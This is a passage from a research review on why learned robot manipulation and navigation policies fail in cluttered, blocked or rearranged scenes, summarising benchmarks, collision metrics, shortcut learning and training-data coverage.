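The best explanation is that the models Fei and colleagues tested could move to the target's usual place without distinguishing the target from nearby objects. In Guru and colleagues' scenes, the room, the camera and the target all change, so the policy has to find the target before it can reach for it. Emukpere and colleagues' experiments with SmolVLA support this explanation, since nearby objects did little harm when an object's position was enough to identify it, but a lot when it wasn't.

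How well a policy copes with clutter probably depends more on what its demonstrations contained than on whether it was fine-tuned or used zero-shot. On the real arm, π0 was fine-tuned on the tested skills and still got worse in clutter. The demonstrations for that arm had no distractors, while LIBERO's training scenes already have other groceries on the table. Adding cluttered demonstrations improved the real arm's results, so unfamiliarity with clutter explains at least part of the problem. Crowded targets are also uncommon in DROID, but nobody has yet retrained the five policies on more crowded data to see whether that helps.

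The number of added objects can't explain the conflict alone, because a single orange did more harm than a dozen scattered objects. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues simultaneously rearranged coloured cubes, changed the lighting and added one neutral-coloured object in simulation, π0 lost only 2 to 5 points at picking up the cubes. The distance between the added objects and the target may matter more than their number. Guru and colleagues packed objects around the target, while Rasouli and colleagues kept them apart, and success fell further in the packed scenes for most of the policies. But the policies and tasks also differed, and none of these studies moved the same distractors closer to the target while keeping everything else the same.

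The effect of a related object has been tested most directly, because Fang and colleagues ran the juice task with and without the orange. Their results also suggest another reason why the average losses in LIBERO-Plus are small. Most added objects are unrelated to the instruction, and an average over many of them can hide the few that make a policy fail almost every time.

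## What goes wrong when the way is blocked, enclosed or rearranged?

Robots knock things over, get stuck or fail to look for what they can't see. In simulated rooms, obstacles in the arm's path lowered the success rates of three vision-language-action models (VLAs) by 9 to 13 percentage points, and 21% to 30% of the remaining successes involved unsafe contact. None of five policies could fetch an object from a closed drawer. Mobile robots can get stuck against obstacles, and one policy that nearly always reached its goal from familiar starting points never reached it from new ones in the same house.

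### Obstacles in the arm's path

RoboPRO, a household benchmark from Li and colleagues, has 80 tasks, such as picking up an apple from a sink or putting a computer mouse on its pad. They are set in a furnished office, a study and two kitchens. In the cluttered version of each task, 6 to 15 extra objects stand at least 5 cm apart in the arm's usual path, so a robot that repeats the standard movement will probably hit one.

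Li and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on 100 demonstrations per task in tidy scenes and another 100 in cluttered ones. A collision-avoiding planner generated the demonstrations, so safe routes do exist in scenes of this kind. Each policy then attempted every task 20 times in each condition, for a total of 1,600 attempts per condition.

For each attempt i, let Gᵢ be 1 if the task is complete at the end and 0 if not, and let Cᵢ be 1 if there was unsafe contact at any point and 0 if not. Over N attempts, the success rate (SR), collision rate (CR) and hard success rate (HSR) are

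$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i G_i \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i \qquad \text{HSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i G_i(1 - C_i)$$

Contact counts as unsafe if an object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). It also counts if the robot keeps pressing on fixed furniture with a force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The robot may brush against a bottle without shifting it.

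| Policy | Success, tidy | Success, cluttered | Hard success, tidy | Hard success, cluttered | Collisions, tidy | Collisions, cluttered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 32% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 56% | 33% | 15% | 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 47% | 28% | 9% | 39% |

In cluttered scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 61% of attempts, but only 48% of attempts succeeded without unsafe contact. About 21% of its successes in clutter therefore involved unsafe contact, compared with 6% in tidy scenes. For π0 and X-VLA, about 30% of successes in clutter involved unsafe contact.

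Collisions can't explain all the failures in these same figures. In every 100 cluttered attempts, π0.5 failed 39 times and made unsafe contact 32 times. Thirteen of the attempts with unsafe contact succeeded, so 19 of the failures involved it. In the other failures, about half the total, the robot hit nothing hard enough to count as unsafe. Even in those 19, it may have failed for another reason, such as a missed grasp.

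Almost all the extra collisions were with loose objects. The share of attempts with such a collision rose from about 3% to between 27% and 37%, depending on the policy, while the share with a furniture collision hardly changed. The problem was worst in the large kitchen, which has a fridge, deep cabinets and storage baskets. There, clutter lowered π0.5's success only from 73% to 65%, but its hard success fell from 64% to 39%, so 40% of its successes in clutter involved unsafe contact, compared with 11% in the small kitchen. The arm may have fewer ways around an obstacle when reaching into deep cabinets, but this is only a guess because the two kitchens also have different tasks.

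Li and colleagues show examples of several errors but do not report how often they occurred. One robot knocked over an orange bottle while carrying another object. Another hit a shelf while moving a drink to a table. A third put an apple down on top of a distractor instead of on the table, which suggests that obstacles can disrupt the end of a movement as well as the route. In a fourth example, the gripper pushed its target too far before trying to grasp it.

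### How many obstacles does it take?

Most of the harm appeared with the first six obstacles, the smallest number in the cluttered scenes. As obstacles increased from zero to six, hard success fell by 16 points for π0.5 and 21 for X-VLA, and collision rates roughly tripled. From six to fifteen obstacles, success and hard success stayed about level, while collision rates rose gradually to 37% and 38%.

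Nobody tested one to five obstacles, so a single well-placed bottle might cause much of the drop in success. The levelling-off is also uncertain, because each policy made only 160 attempts at each number of obstacles. That gives a margin of error of about 8 points, enough to hide a modest further decline. Still, a plateau makes sense. Once the direct route is blocked, the robot needs a detour, and another bottle may make little difference. Success also levelled off at about five scattered objects in the simulated tests of *Distracted Robot*.

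### Is clutter worse than other changes?

Li and colleagues conclude that clutter does far more harm than changes to the image, the objects or the instruction. They tested 13 such changes on 12 tasks of medium difficulty, in both tidy and cluttered scenes. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 6 to 8 points. Unfamiliar objects and furniture textures changed it by at most one point on average. Blurring the image, changing the lighting or shaking the picture slightly raised success by 3 or 4 points, which Li and colleagues think may be partly due to chance.

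On the same 12 tasks, clutter lowered π0.5's success rate from 79% to 51%, a much larger drop than the 7 points from rewording. But these tasks seem unusually sensitive to clutter, because it lowered success by only 9 points across all 80 tasks. The effects of clutter and rewording might be closer over the whole benchmark.

The changes to the image were also mild. The shaking moved the picture by at most five pixels, and the tests didn't include a camera in a new position. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera harmed π0 far more than changing the layout. The tests therefore suggest that obstacles in the arm's path do more harm than small disturbances to the image, but not that they do more harm than visual changes in general.

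### Failing without hitting anything

A robot can avoid every obstacle and still not finish the job. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, then tested them on tasks that included reaching around obstacles on a table. They stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure as soon as the robot broke a safety rule, for instance by touching a protected object, so their success rate is a kind of hard success rate.

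| Policy | Familiar obstacles | Moving obstacles | Unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.3% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| π0.5 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 55.3% | 48.7% | 52.7% |
| UniVLA | 38.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| π0 | 0.7% | 10.7% | 0.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT was the best policy with familiar obstacles but lost 25 points when the obstacles had new shapes, while π0.5 lost almost nothing. π0 nearly always failed in these tests, although it had a 33% hard success rate in RoboPRO's clutter. Because results can differ this much between benchmarks, a hard success rate from one benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model avoids obstacles in general.

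With familiar obstacles, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of attempts and collided in only 2.7%, so about 39% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe failures in which the robot stopped or swung back and forth until time ran out, moved into a position the arm couldn't get out of, or grasped a similar-looking object instead of the target. They don't report how common each error was.

One example suggests that π0.5 had learned more than a fixed detour. With the obstacles removed, a situation absent from its training, the arm went straight to the target. A policy that had only memorised the demonstrated movements would still have taken the detour.

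Cui and colleagues also report that π0.5's collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3% when they rearranged the objects, while its success rate barely changed. They take this as a sign that new layouts make the policy less safe. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. If each condition had 150 attempts, as their test design implies, collisions rose from about four to nine, which could easily be due to chance.

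The tasks were mostly possible. In a related test, the robot had to avoid unfamiliar objects held in a simulated human hand. A planner with full scene information succeeded in 87% of attempts with no collisions, while π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% and collided in 10%.

### What should count as a collision?

A robot sometimes has to touch other things to do its work, such as resting against a mattress while picking something up from a bed, or pushing a jar aside to reach a cup. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer to count harmful consequences, such as a dropped plate or a bottle left on its side. They penalise the robot for moving a supporting object, such as a chopping board, only if the object falls or ends up more than 10 cm from where it started. RoboPRO's limit for objects other than the target is 1 cm, so the same robot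 can look much safer by one standard than by the other.

Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, in which a simulated mobile robot does household chores. The recordings covered 50 tasks, ten for each, and the experts sorted the errors into ten kinds. Failed grasps affected the most tasks. Collisions were also common, although most scenes weren't cluttered. The robot usually hit something it wasn't handling at that moment, which could be part of the task, such as the table where it was about to put plates or the coffee machine it was about to fill.

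The challenge's score, Q, is the share of a task's goals that are met at the end. If the robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but leaves the door open, Q is 3/4. Rasouli and colleagues propose a version that accounts for safety by withholding credit for any object the robot dropped, mishandled or left tilted. If the robot also dropped one of the appliances on the way, their score would be 2/4.

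On 20 tasks, this correction lowered the winner's average only from 0.256 to 0.239, and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. These small reductions don't mean that the robots were careful, because they often failed before moving anything and so had no chance to drop an object. Many unsafe actions also made the robot miss the goal, which left no credit to withhold.

Another version of the score adds points for supporting objects that the robot leaves undisturbed. This raises the winner's average to 0.356, higher than its original score. When cooking cabbage, the robot achieved none of its goals but still scored 0.389. Rasouli and colleagues also report the score the robot would have had if it had disturbed none of the supporting objects, which is a better comparison. For the winner this is 0.395, so it lost about a tenth of the available score by disturbing them. RoboPRO's hard success rate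 avoids results like the cabbage score because an attempt earns nothing unless the robot finishes the task.

Counting collisions or damage also misses carelessness that does no harm, such as racing past a baby without touching it. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) sent robots along fixed routes through simulated kitchens and changed only the type of obstacle. A robot should go more slowly and leave more room around a baby than around a trash bin in the same spot. The policies could tell such obstacles apart but didn't consistently move more carefully around the vulnerable ones, even when the prompt stressed safety.

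### Targets under other objects

When an object covers a cup, the robot has to move that object or reach in from the side. Guru and colleagues tested this with a version of their clutter task in which the extra objects lie on top of the target instead of around it. MolmoAct2 did best in this version, lifting the target in 14.0% of scenes, down from 17.2% when the objects surrounded it. DreamZero fell from 18.0% to 13.8%, and π0 stayed at 2.8%. Piling objects on the target was only slightly worse than packing them around it, but the policies already failed most of the time when the objects surrounded the target.

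In a second pair of tasks, the robot had to put the target and all the surrounding or covering objects into a box. All five policies did at least as well with piles as without. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 14.2% of scenes with piles and 12.1% without. When everything has to go into the box, the robot can start at the top and doesn't have to work out that it must move one object to reach another. Policies may struggle with that step when they have to lift only the target, though most of the differences are within the margins of error and the packing tasks allowed five times as long.

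Learned policies can also fail when a task requires remembering where an object went. In Guru and colleagues' test with the ball and two mugs, the policies succeeded in at most 0.3% of attempts. None of them has a memory of earlier images, so they had no basis for choosing the right mug.

Missing memory can't be the whole explanation, because a separate grasping system that picked a mug at random succeeded in 17.3% of attempts. The learned policies must usually have failed to lift either mug. When Guru and colleagues added a vision-language model to remember the ball and point to the right mug, the grasping system's success rate rose to 28.2%. If the system grasped equally well in both tests, it lifted the chosen mug about 35% of the time, and the vision-language model chose correctly about four times in five. On that assumption, failed grasps were a bigger problem than forgetting.

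### Targets in drawers

None of the five policies succeeded in any of 500 scenes where the target was in a closed drawer. The robot had about 33 seconds to open the drawer and lift the object out. The planner that had filtered the scenes could solve them all, but it had access to the object's location, which camera images can't show while the drawer is closed.

Guru and colleagues call the drawer results uninformative and say the task is plausibly outside the policies' training data. All five policies had trained on DROID, whose instructions almost never mention a hidden target. A zero also doesn't show where a policy went wrong. The policy may not have understood that it should open the drawer, may have missed the handle, or may have opened the drawer but failed to grasp the object.

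The result is still useful to anyone who hopes to use these policies without further training, since household objects are often kept in drawers. But it isn't evidence that VLAs can't learn to take objects out of drawers. RoboPRO's training demonstrations include opening cabinets and taking things out, and π0.5 completed some of its multi-step tasks.

### Rearranged rooms and new starting points

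Early tests of robustness in navigation mostly did not move the furniture. *RobustNav* (2021) disturbed the camera images and movements of agents that had to reach a given point or find a named object in simulated homes. Standard agents did much worse or failed altogether. These results are now dated, and they concern a different problem from furniture blocking the way.

In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) show an agent that had learned by imitating shortest routes. It walked to the fridge in one apartment but failed to get there from the same starting position after the furniture and other objects had moved. This is a single illustrated case, and Yeo and colleagues report no success rates. Their main aim is a method in which a language model analyses an agent's route and then moves furniture to make the next attempt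 harder. The method stops objects from overlapping, but that alone doesn't guarantee that a route to the fridge remains.

A change in the robot's starting point alone can cause failure. In a two-floor simulated house in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts from the region where it had trained and in none of 20 from new places in the kitchen. With so few attempts, its true success rate from the new places could be as high as 16%, but the difference is far too large to be luck. The policy also did relatively poorly on some routes that ran opposite to the order of the pictures of the house it received. It may have learned to travel in the direction of its demonstrations, although those routes also differed in shape. Longer routes and narrow doorways also caused problems, and some attempts ended in a collision or at a doorway the robot couldn't get through.

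### Getting stuck and giving up the search

Simulated homes have usually been emptier than real ones, which makes them easier to walk through. For *LIVIN*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) made digital copies of 30 lived-in homes, with an average of 40 objects per room. ProcTHOR, a widely used program for generating houses, averages 18, and its rooms have less than a quarter as many objects per square metre. In the *LIVIN* homes, a simulated humanoid robot has to squeeze sideways through narrow gaps and step over thresholds. In their tests, robots sometimes failed to locate their destination or get free of obstacles.

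Robots get stuck in different ways. In one attempt in the current version of *IndustryNav* (2025), a test in simulated industrial sites, GPT-5-Mini reached a storage rack and spent 91% of its actions turning instead of moving away. Claude Sonnet 5 kept pushing along a rack, with a collision ratio of 95%, and finished 24 metres from its goal. Gemini 3.8 Flash had few collisions but entered the wrong aisle and ended 18 metres away. The paper presents these as selected examples, not as estimates of how often each error occurs. Because the agents are general-purpose vision-language models, their errors show that getting unstuck is hard but don't show that a skill was tied to one training layout.

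*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) lists similar errors among the most common in its tests. Agents repeatedly bumped into things without learning from it, especially in corners, and some got stuck in a loop of turning their view back and forth. Others stopped searching too soon. One agent, asked to count the ladles in a room, answered before it had looked around properly. In a rearranged home, an agent like this could decide that a cup was missing when it was behind a chair. The paper gives no counts for these errors, so it isn't clear whether agents fail more often from getting stuck or from stopping too soon.

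## Why do skills stay tied to the scenes they were learned in?

Skills stay tied to their training scenes mainly because those scenes are too much alike. A policy can rely on whatever the scenes have in common, and nothing in training corrects this. Changing only the mix of demonstrations more than doubled one policy's success in clutter. Architectural limits, such as a lack of memory and coarse images, probably contribute too, but few experiments isolate their effects.

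These explanations overlap but make different predictions. If policies fail only because they were trained on too few kinds of scene, almost any added variety should help. If they rely on shortcuts, variety helps only when it breaks the link between the misleading cue and the right action. If the architecture is the cause, a policy will keep failing even in scenes that its training covered thoroughly.

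### Game levels and sheep

Researchers studied training variety in simple games before they turned to Minecraft. CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen, generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on.

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Minecraft, where the task was to hunt a sheep. The starting scenes varied in the agent's equipment, the landscape, the nearby creatures, and the number and distance of the sheep. The training sets ranged from 100 to 10 million starting scenes. Agents trained for 25 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then attempted scenes drawn from the full range.

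When the agents trained on only a few scenes, they did well in those scenes and much worse in others. As the number of training scenes grew, performance across the full range of scenes rose, while performance in the training scenes fell, presumably because there were too many to memorise.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent needs as many as 10 million states to close the gap. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the agent with the largest training set can't have seen most of it. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so even if every attempt lasted only half a second, 25 million steps would allow only 2.5 million attempts. Once a set is so large that nearly every attempt starts from a new scene, enlarging it further changes very little. This may be why Zheng and colleagues saw no further gains beyond a certain size, which they interpret as a possible limit on the agent's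 ability to generalise.

Training on more scenes also didn't teach the agent to search. Sometimes the sheep started behind the agent, but the agent never learned to look around before setting off and often went after other objects instead. Varied starting scenes may not be enough, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries, and an agent that rarely turns round will earn few rewards for doing so.

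Zheng and colleagues also argue for Minecraft because it has 2⁶⁴ possible seeds, compared with 2³² in Procgen. But the kind of variety matters more than the amount, because an agent would learn nothing about searching from a billion different landscapes if the sheep it was looking for always stood in front of it.

### Tidy or cluttered demonstrations?

RoboPRO provides the best test of coverage on a robot. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on four sets of demonstrations covering all 80 tasks, then tested it on 12 tasks of medium difficulty. Three of the sets had 8,000 demonstrations each and differed only in how many came from cluttered scenes. The fourth was the full set of 16,000.

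| Training demonstrations | Success, tidy | Success, cluttered | Hard success, cluttered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 tidy | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |
| 8,000 of each | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

The policy's success rate fell by two-thirds when it was trained only on tidy scenes and the scenes then became cluttered, but by only about a sixth when it was trained only on clutter. The model and the number of demonstrations were the same, so the difference must come from what the demonstrations contained. Doubling the mixed set from 8,000 to 16,000 demonstrations made almost no difference, which suggests that adding other kinds of scene would help more than adding examples of the same kinds.

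The effect was also stronger in one direction. A policy trained only on cluttered scenes still succeeded in 66.7% of its attempts in tidy ones, while a policy trained only on tidy scenes mostly failed in clutter. The reason may be that a cluttered scene poses the same problem as a tidy one, plus some others. The smaller differences in the table are less certain. At 20 attempts per task, each rate comes from about 240 attempts, so the five-point difference in clutter between the all-cluttered set and the even mix could be due to chance.

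A collision-avoiding planner produced the cluttered demonstrations, so they taught the arm to go around obstacles as well as making clutter familiar. These benefits are hard to separate, but avoidance probably accounts for only part of the overall benefit. Of the successes in clutter, 66% were free of unsafe contact after training on tidy scenes and 69% after training on cluttered ones. One might expect a larger difference if the policy had mainly learned to avoid obstacles. However, the policy trained on tidy scenes may have succeeded mostly where the obstacles happened to leave its usual route clear.

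The same program also generated the clutter for training and testing, drawing from the same obstacles and placing them by the same rule. Unfamiliar obstacles barely affected policies trained on the full set, so these policies hadn't just memorised what the obstacles looked like. But the placement rule never changed, so someone's kitchen counter, with things stacked, leaning and touching, could still be a new kind of scene.

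### How imitation attaches an action to the wrong cue

Suppose 100 demonstrations show a cup on the left of a table with a blue cloth, and another 100 show it on the right of a table with a white cloth. The policy is trained only to match the recorded movements, and the cup's position and the cloth's color both predict perfectly whether the arm reaches left or right. The cloth is probably easier to learn from because it fills much of the picture, while the cup fills only a small part. Once the policy has learned to use the cloth, its error is close to zero, and training no longer pushes it to use the cup's position. If someone then puts the cup on the right of the table with the blue cloth, the arm still reaches left.

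Position can become a shortcut in the same way, as LIBERO's nearly fixed objects showed.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how much an irrelevant cue, such as the cloth, reveals about a relevant one, such as the cup's position. Their measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 if the cloth reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals the position completely. For two equally large sets of demonstrations with no cloths or cup positions in common, it is

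$$\bar I = \frac{4}{4+C}$$

C is the total variety within the two sets, measured in bits of entropy. A single cloth colour contributes 0 bits, and four equally common colours contribute 2. In the example, each set has one colour and one position, so C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four colours and four positions in each set, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

Even then, the cloth always indicates which set a scene belongs to, and so which side the cup is on. Variety within each set only weakens this shortcut. Removing it requires the sets to overlap, with some blue cloths in scenes where the cup is on the right. These scenes must also be fairly common, because if blue cloths go with cups on the left nine times in ten, a policy that uses only the cloth will still be right most of the time.

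*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives an example of this imbalance. A robot had to take a book from a shelf, and the demonstrations showed two ways of doing it equally often, but pulling the book out horizontally occurred more often against a white background. The test kept the white background and varied the number and position of the other books. The policy often pulled the target book straight out even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations to weaken the link between method and background raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, so the imbalance had probably caused many of the failures.

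### Causal confusion

Shortcuts were a known problem in imitation learning before VLAs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) studied policies that rely on things that accompany an expert's action but do not cause it. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), explains the idea with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This fits the recorded driving well, but when the policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it may never brake.

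The policies in the 2019 experiments therefore performed worse when given more information. The same paper cites driving results in which policies with access to past observations were better at predicting held-out demonstrations but worse at driving. Held-out recordings contain the same coincidences as the training recordings, so testing on them can't reveal a shortcut. Only a test that separates the cue from the right action, such as moving the cup, can reveal it.

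### Shortcuts in current robot policies

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates words from positions. In one task, the robot had to pick either a red or a blue object, with one placed above the other. In training, the word "red" was paired with a downward reach, but in the test the red object was on top. All the objects and places were familiar, so the robot had already learned the necessary movements.

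GR00T-N1.6 chose the right object in 100% of attempts when the instruction named a position, but in only 5% when it named a colour. Guessing would have scored 50%. A score that far below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near chance, because the policy must have systematically chosen the wrong object. Being-H0.5, another VLA, tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction. π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% across the four instructions and often stopped early, so its results don't show a single clear shortcut.

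The number of objects can also mislead a policy. In a packing task from the same study, every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one before the fries. When the test began with a single burger, the policies skipped it and went for the fries. They had apparently learned that one remaining burger meant the first step was done.

Xing and colleagues tested whether the structure of the training data creates such links. In simulation, they trained three policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own object positions and range of camera angles, then tested them with the angles swapped. The policies failed completely when the sets had little internal variety or looked very different from each other. Making the sets more varied or more similar generally weakened the links, and the policies sometimes succeeded. However, more varied object positions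 didn't help a policy that had no language input.

More variety could also do harm. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own view, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero. The change gave the policy a separate cue for every task, which suggests that seeing more kinds of scene is not enough on its own.

The same problem occurred on a real robot arm, where π0 learned to handle two objects, each filmed by a different camera. When the cameras were swapped, it succeeded in only 20% of attempts and often performed the other object's task. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised success to 75% and eliminated the policy's reliance on the camera view. Each original object was still filmed by only one camera, so the policy seems to have learned from the third object that the view doesn't determine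 the task.

Large robot datasets have a similar structure because separate laboratories record them. Open X-Embodiment, a collection widely used for pretraining, has more than a million demonstrations, but Xing and colleagues found that its sub-datasets barely overlap in appearance. When three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset. The study doesn't identify which features of the scene triggered this.

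*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swapped-camera test with a VLA trained only to copy actions. The VLA never completed the requested task, and its shortcut score was 0.73, where 0 means it never performed the task associated with the camera view. The paper's method also trains the policy to predict how the task will unfold, in a form designed to stay the same when the view changes. With this method, success rose to 58% and the shortcut score fell to 0.05.

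In a separate comparison on LIBERO-Plus, Kim and colleagues tested a policy with and without their method, keeping the architecture and added training data the same. The two versions did about equally well in the original scenes, at 82.0% and 81.6%. Under changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise, the policy averaged 38.2% without the method and 69.1% with it. What a policy has to predict in training can therefore greatly affect its robustness, even when its data and architecture don't change.

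Most of these experiments use camera views or backgrounds as the misleading cue, so they show more about how shortcuts form than about how often layout causes them. The closest evidence on layout comes from SmolVLA, which succeeded with familiar pairings of object and area but never with new ones.

### Missing memory and coarse images

Some failures come from the policy itself rather than its training data. In the ball test, policies without memory could not have learned to choose the right mug, however many demonstrations they were given. But missing memory can't explain why an arm reaches for a cup's old position after the cup has moved across the table, because the cup is still in plain view.

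The driving results show that adding memory doesn't always help either. MemoryVLA++, which has a memory, beat OpenVLA-OFT on altered layouts, but the models also differ in other ways, so the gain may not come from memory.

Weak spatial perception is a more likely cause of failures when the objects are visible. SmolVLA kept failing on the open table even with ten times as many demonstrations from the same range of scenes, so a lack of coverage is an unlikely cause. Either the model couldn't extract the right information from the images or the training method didn't teach it to do so.

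*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* looks for the cause in the compromises that fast robot control requires. Its experiments tested versions of InternVL-3.5, a vision-language model, on RefSpatial, a test of locating things in pictures. Reducing the model from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered the score from 27.5 to 6.0. Further training on a mixture of image questions and robot data raised it to 29.5. Replacing the detailed images with a single picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a size typical of fast robot policies, then lowered it to 7.5. At that size, a cup one-twentieth as wide as the image is only about 11 pixels across.

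This is a plausible reason for confusing similar objects in clutter, but the scores come from questions about still pictures. The study didn't test whether a robot with sharper images chose the right object more often. A robot also gets many pictures as it moves, and a wrist camera gives it a closer view.

The same study found that training data matter even when the architecture is fixed. Three versions of one model that differed in pretraining all succeeded in 96% to 97% of standard LIBERO attempts. Their results differed more on CALVIN, where a policy trains in three environments and then attempts chains of five tasks in a fourth. The model completed an average of 3.67 tasks in a row without pretraining, 3.86 after pretraining on robot data, and 4.09 after pretraining on robot data plus image-and-text data.

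### Do shared failures point to shared data?

Guru and colleagues attribute most of the failures in their cluttered scenes to data, because policies with different architectures, all fine-tuned on DROID, failed in similar ways. They had Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, examine 396 randomly chosen DROID demonstrations and count the objects within 1.5 target widths of the target in the image.

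Four or more objects were that close to the target in 69 of the demonstrations, or 17.4%. There were none in 13.6%, one in 27.5%, two in 22.2% and three in 19.2%. Crowded targets are therefore a minority in DROID, but 17% of its tens of thousands of demonstrations would still be thousands. The count is rough because an object far behind the target can look close to it in a 2D image.

These figures don't fit the policies' results especially well. Success fell almost steadily as the number of objects near the target rose from zero, even though targets with nothing nearby are less common in DROID than targets with four or more neighbours. If success depended only on how often DROID contains each kind of scene, it should have been highest with one or two objects nearby. The audit and the test measured closeness differently, so this comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that crowded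 scenes are harder as well as less familiar.

The other part of the argument is that π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero all succeeded in the same 38 of the 1,000 scenes, compared with the 5.5 expected by chance. This overlap is almost certainly not luck, but it could arise without shared training data, just because some scenes are easier than others.

A simple calculation shows this. Suppose 340 of the 1,000 scenes are within the policies' abilities and the other 660 are too hard for all three. To match their overall success rates of 14.1%, 17.2% and 18.0%, the policies would have to succeed in about 41%, 51% and 53% of the 340. If their successes within those scenes are unrelated, the expected number of scenes in which all three succeed is

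$$340 \times 0.41 \times 0.51 \times 0.53 \approx 38$$

Guru and colleagues observed this number. The real scenes surely don't divide so neatly, but the calculation requires no assumption about the policies' training data. The planning-based system TiPToP also performs worse in clutter, which supports the same conclusion.

Failures shared by the three policies don't rule out architecture as a cause either. The policies differ in design but have some of the same limitations, including a lack of memory, and they control the same kind of arm. A shared weakness would also make them fail in the same scenes. RoboPRO's comparison is much better evidence that data matter, because it changed the demonstrations and kept the model the same.

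## What makes learned skills hold up in new scenes?

Training in varied scenes has produced some of the clearest gains. A small mobile robot found its target about twice as often after training in a thousand altered versions of the place where it would work, and a robot arm's success rate in test scenes rose from 47% to 65% when it also trained among distractor objects. Using a motion planner for the movement between grasps also seems to help when objects have moved far. But robots still fail often with every method, and much of the evidence comes from test scenes that closely resemble the training scenes.

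### A thousand versions of one home

ProcTHOR is a program that can generate a nearly endless supply of simulated houses for training robots. It starts from a general description, such as a two-bedroom house with a kitchen and a living area, and fills in the walls, furniture and small objects. A robot trained this way sees a lot of variety, but the houses may look nothing like the place where it will work.

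*Phone2Proc* (Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues, 2022) started from a scan of the real place instead. Someone walks around with a phone for about ten minutes while an app records the walls, doors, windows and large furniture. ProcTHOR then builds simulated versions of the place. In each version, it moves small objects, changes the materials and lighting, and replaces each piece of furniture with another of the same kind and similar size. It also scatters objects such as boxes and dumbbells on the floor so that the robot can't memorise one path through the room. Generating 1,000 versions takes about an hour.

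Deitke and colleagues tested a robot that had to find a named object using an ordinary colour camera and no map. They started with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in ProcTHOR houses, then trained one copy further in the same kind of houses and another in 1,000 versions of the scanned test location. Each copy made 15 attempts in each of five real places, including two apartments, a conference room and a cafeteria. The copy trained on the scanned location succeeded in 70.7% of attempts, and the other in 34.7%.

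This difference is far too large to be luck. Deitke and colleagues report 1.39 times greater odds of success, which seems too low. The success rates correspond to 53 and 26 successes in 75 attempts each, so the odds were about 4.5 times greater. The coefficient behind their figure, 0.33, is close to the difference between the two success rates, so they may have fitted a linear model and interpreted its coefficient as if it came from a logistic one.

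Another comparison shows why the variety mattered. Deitke and colleagues took another copy of the policy trained in ProcTHOR houses and trained it further only in a replica of one of the apartments, which an artist had spent five days building in simulation. This copy succeeded every time in simulation and in 73.3% of real attempts, the same real success rate as the copy trained on varied versions. But when the researchers moved the target in the real apartment by 1.5 metres, the policy trained in the replica failed to find it. Clutter and shifted chairs kept it from exploring properly. When the researchers pushed the dining furniture closer to the wall, the policy stopped at a lamp and signalled that it had found the television, probably because the lamp and television had stood side by side in the replica.

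The policy trained on varied versions coped with all of these changes. Each policy seems to have had only one attempt at each change, so the results are good examples of a memorised layout but weak evidence of how often memorisation causes failure.

Phone2Proc's main limitation is that each place needs its own scan and trained model. It makes a robot robust to changes within a place it has trained for. The other policy's 34.7% success rate is a better guide to what the robot could do in an unscanned place. These results are also from 2022, and ProcTHOR's sparsely filled rooms give a robot less practice at squeezing past things than a lived-in home would.

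### Replaying old movements in altered scenes

A robot that learns by reinforcement can practise in a new scene as soon as a program has generated it. Imitation learning also needs a demonstration in that scene, so training on varied scenes takes more work.

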